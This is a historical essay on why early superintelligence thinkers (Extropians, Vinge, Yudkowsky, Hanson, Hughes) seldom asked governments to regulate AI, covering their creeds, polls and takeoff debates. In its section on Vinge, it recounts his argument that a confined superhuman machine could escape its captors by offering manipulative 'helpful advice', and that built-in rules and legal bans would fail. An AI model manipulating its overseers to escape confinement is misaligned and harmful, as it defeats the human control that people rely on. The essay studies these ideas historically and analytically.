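# Why government action was absent from early superintelligence discussion

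## The early discussion of superintelligence and five explanations for its distance from government

Superintelligence is a mind that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly every field of thought. Between about 1990 and 2010, a small circle of futurists, programmers and philosophers, most of them American, argued on mailing lists and at conferences that superintelligent machines were coming, perhaps within a few decades, and could end human control of history or end humanity itself. Almost none of them asked a government to do anything about it. States already licensed reactors, medicines and aircraft, so given these forecasts, one would expect some members to demand similar control over artificial intelligence. Some of the circle's successors now do, with demands that go as far as an international treaty, while others still oppose regulation. There are at least five possible explanations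 for the early distance from government, and weighing them requires knowing what the circle believed and who belonged to it.

### What the circle believed

The central argument comes from Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any human could. That machine could design a still better one, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile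 enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964* reprints the whole passage. Other quotations omit the condition. The one in *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, published by MIRI, an institute that grew out of the circle, stops just before it.

Good did not write as an alarmist. He opened the paper with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", and he spent most of it on a theory of how groups of brain cells could carry meaning. Turing had seen the danger earlier. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes his 1951 view that people would at some stage have to "expect the machines to take control".

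Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he did not state the assumption this requires, that each improvement is roughly as easy to make as the last. If every generation of machines designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, then after 25 generations the machines are more than ten times as capable as the first. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, capability levels off about 21 per cent above the start.

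Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its popular name, the technological singularity. The term refers to the point at which greater-than-human intelligence comes into being, after which people cannot predict events. In *The coming technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected this within thirty years and argued that laws could not stop it. Members of the circle used the word loosely. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, treat it as a later name for Good's explosion, but Vinge also allowed for computer networks that "wake up" and for biological improvement of the human brain, neither of which requires a machine that redesigns itself.

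Good's argument starts from a machine that already surpasses people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American who became one of the circle's leading theorists, moved the starting point back to a seed AI, a first program below human level that is designed to rewrite and improve itself. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel described it in *The Extropian Creed* (2000) as a simple program with a moderate level of intelligence that modifies its own code and so becomes "smarter and smarter". If people only have to write the seed, a handful of programmers might manage it without a state's budget.

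In a hard takeoff, AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence within hours, days or weeks, while a soft takeoff takes years or decades. Yudkowsky expected something close to a hard takeoff. In late 2008 he debated this at length on the blog Overcoming Bias with the economist Robin Hanson, who argued against a sudden jump by a single project. The speed of takeoff matters for government because a legislature that needs two years to pass a law could not respond in time to a takeoff that lasts a weekend.

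Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's name for an AI whose goals stay benevolent as it improves itself. The goals have to survive every rewrite, including those the original programmers can no longer follow. Good had hoped for a machine that would tell people how to control it, while Yudkowsky wanted one whose goals would make control largely unnecessary.

### Who belonged to it

The circle formed around the Extropians, a mostly libertarian group of transhumanists, who hold that people may and should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. Max More, a philosopher from Bristol who had moved to California, and a friend who wrote as T.O. Morrow published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, in 50 copies by Goertzel's account. They set up the Extropy Institute two years later. More recalled for Roots of Progress that two graduate students with no money started it. The Observer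 (1995) found among the members "computer programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists, and libertarians". Their e-mail list opened in 1991 and hosted most of the argument, but the group also had some standing outside the list. More (1997) told prospective members in *Extropy Institute information* that Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI research, gave the keynote speech at their second conference, in Santa Monica in June 1995.

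*An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* reproduces Wikipedia's list of notable participants, which includes Yudkowsky, Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the cryptographers Hal Finney, Nick Szabo and Wei Dai. Figures for the movement's size are rough. *The Subculture* reports that the Extropians grew from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred around 1990, and Goertzel says their magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997. Most subscribers presumably came for life extension or nanotechnology and never wrote about superintelligence. A published selection from the list's September 1998 discussion of Vinge's singularity (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) contains fifteen posts by eight people.

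A separate list for "Singularitarians" followed in April 1999. Its nineteen-year-old founder, Yudkowsky (1999), reported complaints in *LIST* that the Extropians said too little about what to do now and that none of the people talking had the resources to do anything. He judged the new group "oversupplied with brains relative to money" and proposed to relax his standards for any millionaire who thought he might be interested. In February 2000 he started SL4, short for Shock Level Four, a mailing list for ideas too far beyond most people's sense of the future for ordinary discussion. On 27 July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its declared purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In practice, it planned to build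 a safe AI before anybody built an unsafe one.

The Singularity Institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005 and held the first of its annual Singularity Summits at Stanford in 2006. Yudkowsky opened the discussion site LessWrong in February 2009. Bostrom had by then founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and Dai told his own mailing list in *everything-list and the Singularity* that it sponsored LessWrong. In January 2013 the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

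Links to the present AI industry appear early in the same chronology. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the donor Jaan Tallinn corresponded about the institute's work, and Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, took part in their first telephone call. *Extropia's Children Redux* (Evans, 2023) traces cryptocurrencies, the effective altruism movement and the whole modern debate on AI risk to the Extropians' list. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* describes one such path, in which a participant went from the Extropians to SL4 in its early days, then to LessWrong and a house shared with other veterans in the Bay Area, and eventually to AI safety research. However, many people now in that field were children when the Extropians were writing, and these shared origins do not determine their views on regulation.

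### Three meanings of "absent"

Government action can be absent because nobody mentioned it, because people mentioned it and rejected it, or because somebody wanted it and nobody acted. Each kind of absence requires different evidence.

In his 1999 charter for the Singularitarian list, Yudkowsky said almost nothing about government. He set out headings for popularising the singularity, business ventures, requests for web space or money, software projects, opinion articles and votes, but none for government, law or policy. He did call the scheme "neither exhaustive nor exclusive" and let articles cover general strategy, so a member could still have proposed a law. He also credited the older Extropians' list with "sometimes heated" debates about policy in the remote future. Because an omission like this comes with no stated reason, one can only guess at the motive from the person's other writing.

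Writers of the period discussed and rejected government action much more than the word "absent" suggests. More's 1997 notice advertised *Extropy* as a magazine about how to "move beyond centralized, bureaucratic government" and how markets and voluntary associations could take over its useful functions. Vinge considered laws against superintelligence before dismissing them. Because such writers gave their reasons, a reader can examine what those reasons imply about other cases.

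Unmet demand is the rarest of the three, and its earliest example predates the circle. Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades and suggested that people start an association to deal with its dangers. He also mentioned a proposal for "press-button peace", which would rest on computerised international cooperation. The association would not have been a government body, but it would have been collective action on the problem, and nobody seems to have taken up the suggestion. No article appears to have cited the paper for its remarks on superintelligence until 2012. In an earlier essay, Good (1962) supposed that machines with the right motivation could themselves make "useful political and economic suggestions". Bill Hibbard, who proposed in 2003 that governments regulate AI, is the clearer case of a member of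 the discussion who wanted the state involved and did not get his way.

### Five explanations

Libertarian belief is the obvious explanation. Goertzel described the "vast majority" of Extropians as radical libertarians who wanted to abolish all or nearly all of the state. If that belief kept them from asking for AI regulation, they should have objected on principle to all regulation, including that of drugs and money, whatever they predicted about AI. A member who accepted controls on plutonium but opposed them for AI must have had some other reason, as must a member who opposed them without holding libertarian views.

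The cause may also lie outside the circle, in officials' lack of interest. From about 1987 AI research went through an AI winter, a period of collapsed funding and reputation, and officials had little reason to think that a field which had just disappointed its sponsors would soon produce minds greater than their own. If this explanation is right, officials never raised the subject of superintelligence, even when they paid for AI research or held hearings on neighbouring technologies. Government programmes and testimony would be the places to check this, since the mailing lists can show at most what members thought officials cared about. Lack of state interest cannot by itself explain why someone who had the chance to ask for regulation argued against it.

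People who expected a hard takeoff could see regulation as useless rather than wrong. If AI goes from human level to superintelligence in a few days, no regulator will see a warning in time, and any protection for humanity must already be built into the first machine. A soft takeoff would leave years to notice trouble and pass laws. The explanation therefore predicts that members of the circle who expected a soft takeoff were more in favour of regulation than the others. Hanson's side of the 2008 debate shows that the circle included such members, so the prediction can be checked. A soft-takeoff believer who still wanted no regulation would count against the explanation.

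A preference for a private technical solution differs from a belief in sudden takeoff, though the same people often held both. If a few gifted programmers can write a Friendly seed AI, a government has little to contribute, and it could do harm if it noticed the project, by slowing it with rules, taking it over, or starting a less careful rival programme. We would expect people who reasoned this way to have avoided official notice, advised each other against lobbying, and kept their plans away from agencies. Ordinary discretion is not evidence of this. Yudkowsky made his 1999 list semi-confidential, but the reasons he gave were that members might want to discuss business ideas without giving them away, or to mention their incomes and where they lived.

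Finally, the group may have been too small to pursue policy. In *The SIAI Voice*, the Singularity Institute's first bulletin, Emerson (2004) thanked nine donors for their contributions in March and April, the largest of which was $7,000. The institute was looking for people to match $10,000 in gifts so that it could pay Yudkowsky a "subsistence salary", and the team that was to build the first general AI had two confirmed members. An organisation of that size would not have had an office in Washington. If size was the obstacle, some people should have wanted to work on policy but been unable to, and they should have left traces such as unsponsored proposals or unanswered letters. They should also have turned to policy once they had money. The institute's first big test of this came in the winter of 2005–06, when the investor Peter Thiel offered to match up to $100,000 in donations and the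 fundraiser reached the full sum.

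## Vernor Vinge's 1993 argument that laws could not stop the singularity

### A NASA audience

Vinge first wrote about the singularity in print in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, according to *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. The circle mostly cited a later paper, which he gave at a symposium in Westlake, Ohio, on 30 and 31 March 1993. NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored the symposium. According to the proceedings, *Vision-21* (1993), its purpose was new thinking about the technologies for exploring space over the next thousand years. The other three keynote speakers were the roboticist Hans Moravec, the virtual-reality pioneer Myron Krueger, and Carol Stoker, who worked at NASA on remote-controlled exploration of Mars.

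About 75 people appear on the attendee list. Roughly half gave a NASA address, and many of the others worked for NASA's contractors. Nobody on the list came from Congress or a regulatory agency. The US government therefore heard and published Vinge's warning, but through engineers who worked on rockets and power systems.

Participants at Vinge's own workshop do not seem to have discussed his warning much. They talked about computers for sculptors and about who would have access to the Internet. In the panel discussion, Stoker asked whether people really wanted to build machines that would put them out of business within 50 years. Krueger replied that the work had momentum and that there was a competition to reach the place where she did not want to go. "And if you don't get there first", he added, but Stoker spoke before he could finish. The panel mentioned government mainly as a source of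 research grants, though Moravec also expected it to tax fully automated companies to support a retired humanity.

### The argument

Vinge devoted one section of his paper to whether people could avoid the singularity. He allowed that it might never happen, because machines might be unable to think, or because a single neuron might do so much computing that the hardware of 1993 fell short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. But he argued that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government in the world understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". Each advance in automation would still bring an economic, military or even artistic advantage to whoever had it, so forbidding such advances, he wrote, "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

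Vinge made the argument in a single paragraph and cited no ban that had failed. The only laws he mentioned were fictional ones forbidding machines in the likeness of the human mind.

Vinge dismissed customs along with laws, which weakens the libertarian explanation. Libertarians who object to state coercion usually welcome custom as a better way to restrain people, but Vinge thought both useless for the same reason. He did not argue that a ban would be unjust or badly administered. He may also have disliked the idea of a ban, since he had written sympathetic fiction about a stateless society and his paper repeats Drexler's remark that governments with advanced nanotechnology might decide they no longer need citizens. Still, a reader who favours strict control of medicines and reactors could accept every step of his argument.

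Vinge's argument concerns rivalry between states more than rivalry between companies. A national ban binds every firm in the country, so none loses ground to a domestic competitor by obeying it, but firms or armies abroad could still go ahead. In the case Vinge posed, where every government is afraid, the "someone else" who gets the technology first has to be a government that cheats or a group that no government can control.

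Vinge's argument also does not depend on a hard takeoff, and it would hold even if a parliament had decades to act. He did expect a fast transition. He wondered what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the event, and in the 1998 list discussion that Finney and colleagues took part in, he ranked a very hard takeoff as the likeliest outcome. But he also said that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005, which left legislators at least twelve years. Speed plays no part in his passage on laws. If anything, a slow transition gives rivals more chances to profit from a small lead. Like believers in a hard takeoff, he thought a ban useless, but for a different reason, which is therefore a sixth explanation in addition to the five that the circle's beliefs and circumstances suggest.

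### What a ban would need

Vinge's own paper raises a difficulty for this argument. He objected to Good that an ultraintelligent machine would be no more a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. If so, the state that builds one first gains nothing lasting, and a frightened government has a selfish reason to stop. The argument can survive this because each earlier improvement in automation still brings an advantage, and nobody knows which one is the last safe one. Vinge thought the triggering event might surprise even the researchers, whom he imagined protesting that "We were just tweaking some parameters". A ban on the last step alone would fail because nobody could identify it, while a ban broad enough to be safe would also make states give up the advantages of the earlier steps.

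Whether a treaty could hold depends on how well states can catch cheating. Suppose two rivals value mutual restraint at 0, a lead over the other at 10, falling behind at −10, and a race at −2 each because of the shared danger. Each state does better by building, whatever its rival does, so both end up at −2 when they could have had 0, as Vinge's argument implies. Now add inspectors who catch a secret programme in time to stop it with probability *d*, and a penalty that leaves the caught state at −10. Cheating on a rival that keeps its word is then worth 10(1 − *d*) − 10*d*, or 10 − 20*d*. If inspectors catch more than half of all cheating, this falls below zero, and a state does better by keeping the treaty. The figures are invented, but they show that Vinge's conclusion follows only if inspection is poor or governments fail to punish what inspectors find.

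Vinge did not discuss inspection, but one of his other claims suggests that it would be hard. He thought that the singularity might come through intelligence amplification, the improvement of human minds by computers, networks and interfaces, and that most of the people developing it did not recognise it for what it was. An inspector could hardly tell such work from ordinary computer science. The paper gives more reason to think that inspection could work for AI itself. Vinge expected self-aware machines to arrive only after hardware substantially more powerful than the brain, and on an optimistic estimate, only a few of the world's largest computers in 1993 were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Treaty proposals of the 2020s rely on the fact that inspectors can count such hardware.

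Arms control at the time gave mixed evidence about Vinge's argument. On 24 March 1993, six days before the symposium, President F. W. de Klerk told South Africa's parliament that the country had built six nuclear bombs and then dismantled them. South Africa had given up about as compelling a military advantage as exists, but it had also built the bombs in secret, as Vinge's argument would lead one to fear.

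### What Vinge proposed instead

Vinge doubted technical controls as much as legal ones. Drexler had argued that people could confine a superhuman machine, physically or by rules, and so examine and use its results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who thought a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take about half a minute of the captors' time, so the prisoner could soon devise some "helpful advice" that would incidentally set the prisoner free.

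Vinge used the competition argument again against rules built into the machine's mind. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a weaker machine, and that human rivals would prefer the stronger and more dangerous one. This argument also counts against any private attempt to build a safe AI, unless that attempt succeeds first. Yudkowsky's institute later set out to build a safe AI before anyone built a dangerous one.

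Vinge argued that although people could neither prevent nor confine the singularity, they could influence how it started. He compared it to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, and suggested that starting with intelligence amplification might be better. He thought this would be easier than pure AI because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans. His suggested projects included chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, software to make groups more effective than their members, nerve-to-silicon links for artificial limbs, and experiments connecting the developing brains of animal embryos to simulated neural structures. He added that AI research should not receive less money. These proposals left the state a role in funding research but not in regulating it. Vinge had little hope that such tools would improve politics, remarking that in a political setting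 his group software would only strengthen whoever made the rules.

Vinge was not sure that amplification was safe either. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the slightly changed version for *Whole Earth Review*, he admitted that he had hoped to find some clearly safer approaches and had not. He wrote that amplified individuals might keep their human aggression and form a "rather sinister elite", and that a machine designed from scratch might turn out kinder.

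Vinge's view of bans had barely changed twelve years later. In slides for a September 2005 talk, Vinge (2005) referred to "very good arguments" that banning forms of research was "an exercise in futility", and he noted that nobody could ban secret military work on intelligence amplification. By then he explicitly wanted a soft takeoff, in which people might keep some control over events. A hard takeoff, perhaps in less than 100 hours, could be beyond any rational planning, and he thought one way it might happen was as "the chaotic climax of a military arms race".

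The military rivalry that made bans futile in his 1993 argument was now also a route to the outcome he feared most. He recommended more public research, with benefits for as many people as possible, rather than the arms control one might expect. He still thought a hard takeoff plausible or even likely, so he is not a clear example of a soft-takeoff believer who rejected regulation. But he hoped for a gradual transition, and he still saw no use for laws.

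### The comments that Robin Hanson collected

Five years after the symposium, Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and a two-week discussion followed on the Extropians' list. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013), in *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*, later reprinted comments by eight of the thirteen. None of the thirteen seems to have challenged Vinge's claim that laws could not stop the singularity, and only a few mentioned political institutions. These omissions prove little by themselves, because Hanson had asked about the concept, not policy.

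The novelist David Brin said the most about public institutions. He saw Vinge's idea as part of a long tradition of transcendental hopes, which often come with contempt for existing society. He thought a singularity was likely, and he feared the alternative more, because weapons of mass destruction were spreading to small groups and individuals. Brin valued his culture's suspicion of authority, but he warned that people who took it as far as mistrusting "even our best institutions" might break Western civilisation apart before a singularity came. His remedy was mutual accountability through open flows of information, on which, he argued, science, justice, democracy and free markets all depend. Brin was unusual among these writers in defending public institutions, but he did not ask them to regulate AI.

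Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He thought a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people and corporations, and that the "stickiness" of institutions would slow its effects. Large improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries. Hanson also expected progress without a sudden break. If belief in a hard takeoff explains why early writers ignored regulation, More and Hanson should have been the most open to it, but neither mentioned it. More treated institutions as a source of friction and did not suggest that anyone might use them deliberately.

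The Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg came closest to answering Vinge, though he was asking whether one group could use a technology such as superintelligence to dominate everyone else. He used nuclear weapons as a test case. The United States could not control their development worldwide, but the nuclear powers eventually managed to discourage their spread. Governments had thus partly restrained a technology of enormous military value, which is a counterexample to the claim that a ban only hands the advantage to someone else. Sandberg did not make this argument, and concluded only that rival groups and early prototypes would probably keep any one owner of superintelligence from dominating the rest.

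Other commentators mentioned society but not the state. Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, thought that anyone who passed through the singularity would still have to protect themselves from an outraged and envious humanity. Vinge answered that such beings would soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend much on those who stayed behind. Alexander Chislenko, another transhumanist, hoped for a "free-market Society of Mind" whose members would coordinate their goals without coercion. This was a libertarian ideal for the world after the singularity, and he did not address whether a law could prevent the singularity.

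Yudkowsky argued in his comment that people could not avoid the singularity. Vinge had thought a ban merely futile, but Yudkowsky went further and argued that any deliberate attempt to delay the singularity would raise the chance of "another dead world". He believed a long approach to it would bring wars fought with nanotechnology, which a quick transition through AI would avoid. In the list discussion, he did imagine help on a scale that only states had ever provided. He thought he could build a machine of superhuman scientific ability within five years, given enough computing power and "the assistance of a Manhattan Project".

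## The politics of the Extropians and other transhumanists

Yudkowsky imagined a Manhattan Project for AI on the Extropians' mailing list. The Extropians had a written creed that included a good deal about the state. Max More wrote it and revised it repeatedly for more than a decade, so its versions show how their official view of government changed. Other transhumanists had similar hopes for technology but were less libertarian. If libertarian belief explains why almost nobody asked for laws on superintelligence, we would expect these transhumanists to have asked for them.

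### The Extropy Institute and its creed

The Extropy Institute, which described itself on its web page *Support our future* as "a networking ideas exchange", published More's magazine, ran the list and held five conferences between 1994 and 2001. Moravec gave the keynote speech at the first conference, in Sunnyvale, California, on how robots would inevitably supersede people. James Hughes wrote in *The Politics of Transhumanism* (2002) that most Extropians never met another member in person and knew the movement only through its e-mail lists, which attracted thousands of subscribers in their first decade. A shared text therefore mattered more than it would in a club with meetings. When a member asked in December 1998 what now set Extropians apart from other transhumanists, More answered that it was their agreement with the Extropian Principles.

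The principle that dealt with government was for several years called Spontaneous Order. A spontaneous order is a pattern that arises from many people's separate decisions without anyone designing it. The usual example is the market as described by the economist Friedrich Hayek. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of buyers use less of it without needing to know why. In *Order Without Orderers*, More (1991) told transhumanists that because they wanted powerful technologies and enormous social changes, they were "obligated to think about appropriate constraints on the pursuit of our goals". He argued that the constraint should be respect for spontaneous order. His co-founder T.O. Morrow also published an essay in *Extropy* that year on privately produced law, the idea that competing firms could supply courts and police.

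The creed became more political over time. In the August 1992 version, which the Lifeboat Foundation has reposted, More wanted to remove "natural, social, biological, and psychological limits" on people. By January 1996 his list of limits began with political ones. More (1996), in *The Extropian Principles*, wrote that society was "evolving away from tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy" towards power shared among autonomous agents, whose plans the market would coordinate. He argued that no group of experts could understand an economy well enough to control it, and that prices carried more information than any organisation could gather. This made Extropians "skeptical of political solutions". He also warned against the faith that an outside force, such as God, the state or extraterrestrials, would solve people's problems.

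Members argued about the principle almost as soon as More posted this version to the list. One of the oldest members recalled that in 1991 the creed had contained a principle called Cooperative Diversity instead, and he preferred the older name. He argued that everything that happens is in some sense spontaneous, so governments could count as spontaneous orders too. More (1996), in *Re: The Extropian Principles*, replied that a spontaneous process could have results hostile to spontaneous order. Property rights and prices ordered a market, and he could see no equivalent in the brutality, accident and false belief that had produced powerful governments.

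Eight days later More announced that he would drop the principle. He had been considering this for well over a year, because most people did not understand the term and it might imply that Extropians liked every spontaneous order. He first planned to replace it with a principle of Self-Ownership. In 1998 he chose Open Society instead, and he told a correspondent who favoured an economy without money that he had also dropped "any talk of markets as fundamental". A moneyless system would be compatible with the new principles if someone could make it work.

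The new text, *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998), was milder about the state. More left out the remark about outgrowing democracy and now favoured the rule of law. He described law and government "not as ends in themselves but as means to happiness and progress", and supported whatever laws seemed best at keeping society open. He was now sceptical only of "coercive" political solutions. In February 1999 he told the list that an Extropian did not have to be a libertarian, and in December 2001 a member found that neither the Principles nor the Institute's FAQ contained the word. But much of the old suspicion remained. More still rejected "coercive central control by self-proclaimed experts", and he still recommended *The Machinery of Freedom*, in which David Friedman argues for a society without a state.

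Hughes dates this revision to 2000 and attributes it to the movement's critics, its broader membership, and More's own development. However, the copyright notice is from 1998, and More had doubts about the principle by 1995, before the rival transhumanist association existed. The reasons he gave in 1996 were more about clarity than politics.

After 1998, an Extropian could have supported a law on AI without contradicting the movement's principles, provided that the law kept society open and progressing. More himself proposed no such law. In the next edition, *Principles of Extropy*, More (2003) wrote that the principles specified no policies.

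### Drugs, cryonics and encryption

Members had met government mainly as an obstacle to things they wanted to do. The clearest evidence in the creed concerns drug approval. In 1996 More wrote that Extropians resisted people who used "the institutionalized coercion of the State" to impose their views of the "safety and effectiveness" of ways of experimenting on oneself. He did not name the Food and Drug Administration, but a company must show that agency that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it in the United States. More's reading list also included *Smart Drugs and Nutrients*, a guide to substances meant to improve mental performance.

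The Principles present cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them, as a goal, without raising any grievance about it. More, a pioneer of the practice in England, listed it among the "interim measures" against death. By then, its American practitioners had been in serious legal trouble. In January 1988 the coroner's deputies in Riverside County, California, searched the premises of the cryonics organisation Alcor for the frozen head of 83-year-old Dora Kent, because the coroner suspected that Alcor's staff had begun the procedure before she died. The staff had hidden the head, and a court stopped the coroner from examining it.

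More did not mention encryption in the 1996 Principles, though several of the best-known participants on the Extropians' list were cryptographers. US law then treated strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. From 1993 to 1996 federal investigators considered whether to prosecute Phil Zimmermann, whose encryption program PGP had spread abroad over the Internet. Hal Finney, a regular contributor to the list, had helped him write it. Members who followed these cases had reason to think that regulators misunderstood new technology and then threatened its makers. It is an inference that this experience shaped their politics, since the Principles contain only the complaint about medicines.

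More's argument against drug approval does not extend easily to superintelligence. He wanted people to be free to judge the risks and benefits for themselves and to take responsibility for the outcome. This makes sense when the person taking a drug is the one it may harm, but a superintelligent machine that escapes control endangers people who never accepted the risk. Someone who held More's view about medicines could therefore have supported strict controls on AI, just as many libertarians support laws against reckless driving.

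More's argument about expert knowledge applies to AI. If officials cannot understand an economy, they may not understand a machine that its own programmers find hard to follow. But prices are a poor substitute for their judgment here. Prices reflect what buyers and sellers want, but they don't reflect the danger to everyone else unless a law makes the seller pay for it. More did not address this problem in the Principles.

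The creed also gave members little reason to look for dangers. In 1996 More listed artificial intelligence among some fifteen technologies that would transform lives for the better, and he attacked environmentalists who issued "irresponsible doomsday predictions". He mentioned the singularity once, as something that "some of us" expected, and by 1998 he had removed that sentence. According to Hughes, Extropians occasionally discussed technological catastrophes on the list, but they usually dismissed them as easy to fix or as acceptable given the rewards. People who expected good things from superintelligence could favor leaving it unregulated even if they were not libertarians.

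Some Extropians did take part in politics. In 1992 Los Angeles voters elected the artist Natasha Vita-More, later More's wife, to a local office on the Green Party ticket, with transhumanism as her platform. She left after one year of a two-year term because she found the Greens "too far left". In 2001 she announced the Progress Action Coalition, a political action committee to defend new technologies, including AI, against a broad range of opponents. Among them were Greenpeace and Bill Joy, the co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who had called in April 2000 for relinquishment, his term for deciding not to develop a dangerous technology at all. At the 2001 conference another leading Extropian, Greg Burch, described the movement as encircled by religious, Green and socialist enemies. The committee may never have amounted to more than a press release, as Hughes suspected, but it was the Extropians'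 one plan for lobbying, and its purpose was to prevent restrictions. This counts against the idea that they failed to ask for regulation only because they were too few to lobby.

### How many members were libertarians

In 2000, Goertzel estimated that the "vast majority" of Extropians were radical libertarians, but this was an impression. The best figures come from a poll of the Extropians' list in February and March 2002, which Hughes reports.

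| Political identity of respondents, 2002 | Share |
|---|---|
| Libertarian, or anarchist/self-governance | 56% |
| US-style liberal to left | 18% |
| Other | 15% |
| Apolitical | 7% |
| US-style conservative or moderate | 5% |

In his main text, Hughes counts the "other" group as mostly supporters of a minimal state, which would raise the anti-government share to 71 per cent, but he does not give the answers behind this. He also does not report how many people took part. Even a random sample of 100 would give the main figure a margin of error of about ten points either way, and people who answer polls on a mailing list are not a random sample. The first category also mixes two groups, since some anarchists are on the left. The poll came ten years after the movement's most militant writing, by which time Hughes thought more non-libertarians were speaking up. The poll is evidence of a libertarian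 majority and a sizeable minority with other views.

Hughes also took part in the dispute he described. He taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut and wanted transhumanism to embrace social democracy. After presenting the first draft of his paper in 2001, he helped to reorganise the World Transhumanist Association and became its secretary. Some Extropians saw this as an attempt to make the association "a vehicle for left politics". He discloses all this in a note. His general description of the movement as male, affluent and American needs some care, because although more than 80 per cent of the poll's respondents were men, 30 per cent earned under $10,000 a year and only 24 per cent earned $100,000 or more. Hughes supposed that many of the poorest were students.

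The poll does not connect politics to opinions about AI. On average, respondents expected the next radical change in humanity's future in 2017, and 21 per cent expected no such single event, but Hughes does not break these answers down by political group. In individual cases, libertarian politics and the expectation of a Singularity could go together. When Yudkowsky announced his strategy, *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), to the list on 1 January 2000, his e-mail signature included the phrases "Voting for Libertarians" and "Heading for Singularity".

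### Transhumanists who favoured regulation

The World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded in the late 1990s, deliberately admitted people of all political views. It had 1,500 basic members by 2002 and about 5,000 members by 2007. Hughes surveyed the membership in 2003, 2005 and 2007, and each time left-wing respondents outnumbered conservatives and libertarians together by about two to one. Answering was again voluntary, and Hughes was himself a left-wing officer of the association, but a bias would have to be very large to turn a libertarian majority into a two-to-one majority for the left.

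More helped its members draft a Transhumanist Declaration in 1998. The Declaration treated extinction as a real possibility, which More's Principles had not, and said it would be tragic if intelligent life ended in "some disaster or war involving advanced technologies". It called for forums for rational debate and a social order able to carry out responsible decisions. It also argued that people had a better chance of turning new technology to their advantage if they were open to it than if they tried to ban it. So even this politically mixed group shared the Extropians' dislike of prohibition.

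The association came closest to discussing government action on superintelligence in its 1999 FAQ. In answer to a question about how posthumans would treat ordinary humans, the FAQ recommended stable democratic traditions and extending the rule of law to the international level. Elsewhere it argued that peace and cooperation between countries would make the irresponsible use of dangerous technologies less likely. Hughes read the first answer as a case for "global police institutions" that could protect humans and posthumans from each other. The FAQ did not go that far, and it proposed no rule about who might build a superintelligent machine or how.

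Hughes wanted more from the state than the association's founders did. In 2002 he argued that only "publicly accountable state regulation" could reassure the public about new technologies, and that government should make them safe, effective and available to all. His examples were retraining for workers who lost their jobs to automation, public oversight of power plants and waste dumps, and subsidies for life extension. His model was a fictional world government in a book by the historian Warren Wagar, which allowed, subsidised or banned genetic enhancements at a pace that most of humanity could follow. Hughes discussed the singularity as a belief. He thought it appealed to libertarians because it would arrive without any collective action, and he compared it to the Second Coming.

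Other left-leaning futurists whom he cites left the same gap. In 1996, when the Extropians were most active, David Berube, who was close to the movement, argued that the possible misuse of nanotechnology was grave enough to require strong state intervention, but his argument did not concern AI. Damien Broderick, an Australian novelist on the Extropians' list, wrote a book about the singularity, but he asked the state for a guaranteed income for people who lost their jobs to machines.

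Four years later, Hughes (2006), in *Democratic Transhumanism*, told a transhumanist audience that there was "a legitimate role for regulation". He listed ten groups for the movement to win over, among them disabled people seeking assistive technology, feminists, animal rights activists and poor countries. None of the ten had a particular interest in AI safety, and one campaigned for less regulation of drugs that act on the brain. This time he connected policy to the singularity. He wanted everyone to have equal access to enhancement technologies before it came, so that it would not make inequality permanent. He did not discuss whether people could keep control of the machines.

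By 2013, Hughes ran the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank for left-wing transhumanists, who had begun to call themselves technoprogressives. In *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, Hughes (2013) wrote that they accepted that AI might advance rapidly but insisted that public policy had to make the results safe. They also thought that other people exaggerated the likelihood of a hard takeoff, and that a gradual accumulation of effects was far more probable and "more amenable to democratic control". The takeoff explanation predicts this link between expecting gradual change and supporting public policy.

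But in 2013 Hughes was still only asking whether to call for government action. He asked whether technoprogressives would support international police action against unsafe AI, as states had attempted against weapons of mass destruction, and recalled that those efforts had led to the invasion of Iraq. He also asked whether they would support Internet off-switches, which could contain a dangerous AI but would also help governments like China's censor the Internet. He answered neither question, and ended by inviting readers to start forming their own views.

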